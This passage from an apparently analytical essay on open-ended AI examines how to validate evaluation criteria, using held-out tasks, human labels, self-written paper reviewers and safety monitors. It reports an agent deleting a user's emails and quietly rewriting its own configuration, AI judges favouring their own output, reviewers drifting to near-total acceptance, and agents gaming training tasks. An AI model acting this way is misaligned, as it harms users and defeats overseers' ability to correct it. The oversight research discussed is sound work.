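Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to find out which part of an experienced hyperagent helped it with a new task. Moving the improver alone helped almost as much as moving the whole hyperagent. Moving the task-solving agent alone typically produced a gain of only 0.100, though the results varied widely (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.560).

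Testing a concept by removing it can underrate it if it has a substitute. If two concepts do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both would be disastrous. Testing every pair would catch this, but the number of tests grows quickly, and a store of 100 concepts already has 4,950 pairs. The test can also overrate a concept that other work has come to depend on. A company that keeps all its records in an awkward code would suffer if it lost the code, but a different code might have served it better from the start.

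A concept that has no use yet will fail the test however valuable it later becomes. Cao and Yang also want to train proven concepts into the model itself, so that it no longer has to look them up. That would make them much harder to remove, because a trained network has no separate entry for each concept that someone could delete.

### Held-out tasks

Another check is to see whether a criterion leads to good performance on tasks that had no part in the search. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe a version for robots. A robot first explores without any assigned task, guided by signals such as novelty or its own improvement. Researchers then test it on tasks drawn at random from those a user might request. The best settings for the robot's controller are

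$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{g\sim\tau}\Big[\mathbb E_{\pi(a\mid s,g,\theta)}\,R(g)\Big],$$

where $g$ is a task, $\tau$ is the distribution of possible tasks, $\pi$ is the robot's rule for choosing action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R(g)$ is its total reward on the task. A criterion for exploration is good, by this measure, if it prepares the robot for the average task. The test assumes that somebody can list the possible tasks or draw a representative sample. That is feasible for a table with a few objects on it, but much harder for a house.

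Held-out tasks provided a useful check when Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing which agents to modify next. The agents started with random choice. In every run, they soon added a bonus for agents with few offspring, such as

$$w\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n+1}},$$

where $n$ is the agent's number of offspring, $N$ is the total number, and $w$ determines the size of the bonus. Some later rules also rewarded diversity and explored more widely when progress slowed.

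| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Rules the agents wrote | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| The researchers' rule | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

The agents' rules looked sophisticated, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the rules worked better than random choice. Someone who had only read the code might have concluded otherwise.

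Hiding the test tasks prevents agents from learning the answers, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, agents can still game the tasks they train on. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may also share its weaknesses, so a trick that inflates scores on the training tasks can inflate them on the held-out tasks too.

A hidden set also becomes less reliable when a program uses it repeatedly to choose among evaluators. Suppose a program writes 100 evaluators, each right 60% of the time, and tests them on the same 50 examples. If their errors are independent, the top scorer will typically get about 76% by luck. Iacob and colleagues therefore choose evaluators on one set of examples and report final results on another.

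### Comparison with human choices

Researchers usually check evaluators of papers and proofs against human labels, which contain errors. Random errors have little effect on a comparison between evaluators. Suppose 10% of the labels on accepted and rejected papers are wrong at random. An evaluator that is right about 80% of papers will still agree with more of the labels (about 74%) than one that is right about 70% (about 66%).

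Systematic errors are worse because an evaluator can learn them. If reviewers always undervalued a certain kind of paper, and this made ten labels in 100 wrong, a perfect evaluator would match only 90 labels, while one that had learned the reviewers' prejudice could match all 100. The anchor would then give the worse evaluator the higher score. Zhang and colleagues warn that their system would reproduce such biases and might amplify them. They also suggest that reproducing a hidden preference in a program could make it easier for people to notice and correct.

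New human judgements aren't always a remedy. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the risks of open-ended AI, that language models can learn to produce persuasive but incorrect work. They also worry that people's preferences will gradually adapt to what machines produce, in which case agreement between people and an evaluator could rise because the people had changed. Older judgements avoid this shift, but they can't cover concepts introduced later, and Gangloff found human choices of new definitions particularly hard to predict.

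### Evaluators left to themselves

Using a language model as judge saves human effort but introduces another bias. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise their own output and favour it when they act as evaluators. Iacob and colleagues cite this work as a reason to keep an anchor outside the system, and their own reviewers show a similar pattern.

The baseline reviewer accepted machine-written papers more readily than human ones. It accepted a larger share of papers from both Red Queen writers than from the writer in its own search. If the reviewer was showing self-preference, it favored text from the language model it shared with all three writers, rather than text from the writer in its own search. Alternatively, the machine-written papers may have been better than the human ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need papers from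 several models that human judges considered equally good.

In self-rewarding training, a model learns from its own judgments. Its performance can improve for a while even as those judgments get worse. This happened in R-Zero, where a model trained on the answers it gave most often. Rising scores over a few rounds are therefore weak evidence that the criterion is still sound.

The paper reviewers in one Hyperagents run show how quickly a self-written standard can change. The figures come from the system's own records.

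| Generation | Accuracy | Papers accepted | Good papers accepted | Bad papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

"Good" and "bad" here mean papers that the conferences accepted or rejected. Generations 55 and 64 of the reviewer were almost equally accurate but applied very different standards. By generation 66, the reviewer accepted nearly everything. The improver's notes attribute this leniency to instructions such as "critical yet fair", although nobody tested this explanation separately. The improver detected the problem because it could compare the reviewer's verdicts with the conferences' decisions, and it then wrote stricter rules.

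The hyperagents also wrote code to detect when one verdict dominated. In one case, a reviewer had accepted 99% of papers, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after correction. Counting verdicts requires no label for any individual paper, but someone must know roughly how many papers deserve acceptance. If half do, a reviewer that accepted half the papers at random would still pass the check.

### Control and creativity

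Even with a reliable check, the experimenter must still decide how much freedom to give a search. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between control and creativity. They distinguish what the experimenter ideally wants, the explicit incentives in the program, and the incentives that the resulting agents act on. In ordinary optimisation, the program's incentive is usually a direct translation of what the experimenter wants, such as accuracy for an image classifier. In an open-ended search, it is often a guess about what pressure will eventually lead to something valuable, so the experimenter has less control over the result.

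Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating biological evolution as if its purpose were to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, which seem unrelated to that purpose. Humans act on other incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, and can use birth control to satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on this freedom from evolution's explicit incentive. They suggest it may be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives of the search that produced them.

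The example looks less reassuring from the designer's side. People approve of human values partly because they have them. A designer who cared only about reproduction would regard birth control as a failure. Someone running an open-ended search is in that designer's position, and her agents might come to pursue goals she would find worthless or harmful.

Tying agents tightly to their original incentive is dangerous too. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns all available resources into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal. It could understand that the goal was trivial and still pursue it. More control therefore helps only if the designers chose the incentive well.

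### Goals under a human purpose

Baldassarre and colleagues propose to let robots form their own goals, but only to serve purposes that people set. Part of their concern is that a robot guided by curiosity alone can spend its time on surprising but useless actions. In a home, it might also search a personal bag or break something fragile.

In their framework, a purpose is what a person wants, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot represents it as a "desire", which doesn't depend on any particular place. In each new setting, the robot finds goals that satisfy the desire, such as putting the bananas in a basket and the pineapples in a case. Designers can build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot can learn others, called missions, by interacting with users, but a built-in criterion still guides how it learns them.

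This form of control can leave a lot of room for exploration. A user might ask a robot to learn everything it can about handling fruit and vegetables, without naming any tasks. The robot would choose what to try within a subject that somebody cares about.

Baldassarre and colleagues count a robot's desire as aligned with a person's purpose if the two correspond to the same outcome in every setting. Suppose a user wants fruit sorted by type, but the robot has learned to sort it by colour. Both rules sort red apples and yellow bananas the same way, so nobody would notice the mistake until someone brought home green apples. A desire can therefore pass every earlier check and still fail in a new setting, and an open-ended robot is supposed to handle new settings.

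Baldassarre and colleagues list this alignment problem as a remaining challenge, along with how a robot should choose between conflicting desires, for example when its battery is low and the fruit is only half sorted. They suggest that purposes could also rule out harmful behaviour, but leave the general problem of aligning AI with human values for later work.

### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that people must address the risks of open-ended systems before deploying them on a large scale. At one point they go further and say before further development. Their main argument starts from Hughes and colleagues' definition of novelty, under which there will always be later artifacts that today's observer predicts worse. If $h(A)$ is the harm from artifact $A$ and $M_t$ is what the observer knows at time $t$, the estimated risk is

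$$R_t(A)=\mathbb E[h(A)\mid M_t].$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is at most $\epsilon$. A system could produce one artifact below the limit and a later one above it, so approving the first doesn't show that the system will stay safe.

This is a good argument against relying on a single inspection, but it doesn't show that an open-ended system will become dangerous. An endless series of new chess puzzles could be unpredictable and harmless. Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The risk also depends on what a system can produce or do. An agent with access to someone's email can do much more damage than a program that designs obstacle courses.

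Two recently reported incidents involved OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on behalf of its users. In one, it began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Neither system was fully open-ended, and these individual reports don't measure how often such failures occur. But they show that a person may notice a problem in time and be unable to act, or notice it too late.

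Inspection also becomes slow at scale. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. Reviewing each one for a minute would take a person about eight working years. Sheth and colleagues suggest that lightweight automatic monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to better evaluators or people. If a monitor flagged 1% of the million, people could review those cases in about 170 hours. But nobody would look at the other 99%, so the monitor has the same weakness as any surrogate evaluator.

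Sheth and colleagues also propose limits on how much artifacts may change at each step, rules the system must never break, and overseers that evolve alongside it. An evolving overseer could keep up with new kinds of artifact, but somebody would have to check whether it was still applying the right criteria.

They describe safety, speed and novelty as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. That seems too strong. Fixing an agent's stop control, for example, could make it safer without making it slower or less inventive. The trade-off is more plausible for a system that already has all the safeguards that barely affect speed or novelty.

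### What people should keep

These proposals differ in which part of the process they leave in human hands.

| Source | What the system may change | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Baldassarre and colleagues | Its goals in each setting, and how it represents what users want | The purposes and the built-in needs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its methods and its improver | The tasks and the evaluation |
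| Iacob and colleagues | The code of its evaluators | The anchor and the replacement rule |
| *Beyond Fixed Representations* | In future systems, its concepts and the standards for judging them | Oversight, outside validation and limits on self-modification |

Besides keeping the evaluation fixed, Zhang and colleagues restrict what the agents can reach. The agents run their code in isolated containers with no general internet access and limited time and memory. The researchers log the agents' prompts, outputs and code changes, and have published the logs for others to inspect. They expect such safeguards to become harder to maintain as systems improve, because an agent may change itself faster than people can audit it.

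Cao and Yang come closest to keeping only the power to stop and inspect a system, because they would eventually let it revise its own standards. They worry that it might drift from its original objectives, game its estimates or create harmful concepts, and they write that the mechanism that would make it open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. They therefore want human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start, but they don't specify which parts of the evaluator should stay fixed.

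Someone who can only stop and inspect a system still needs a criterion for when to stop it, but unlike an anchor, this criterion doesn't have to exist in advance. She may recognise a bad result that she would never have thought to prohibit, much as a visitor to Picbreeder recognises a good image. This flexibility is valuable as long as she can understand the results and they arrive slowly enough for her to examine them.

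The main objection to these controls is that they may prevent the discoveries the search is meant to produce. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency largely decides what they work on and restricts what they may tell one another. The controlled society will probably miss important discoveries, but the free one may spread methods for making weapons. Sheth and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that they don't want broad limits on open-ended research, and that they would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

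The central agency in the comparison controls both what scientists explore and what they release. A laboratory can separate the two by letting a program explore freely in isolation and checking its results before releasing them. This avoids some of the conflict, but some ideas can be fully tested only by using them. For example, a new way to measure heart rhythm eventually has to be tried on patients.

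There is little direct evidence of how much a search is limited when researchers control its criteria. In the Hyperagents experiment on choosing parents, the researchers' rule scored at least as well as the agents' own, so keeping control of that rule did not visibly reduce performance. But the test measured performance on known tasks, and the objection to control is about discoveries that nobody knows how to measure yet. Zhang and colleagues also report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the cause. Letting the agents change the evaluation would test this, but the researchers would still need a separate standard to tell whether any further progress was real.
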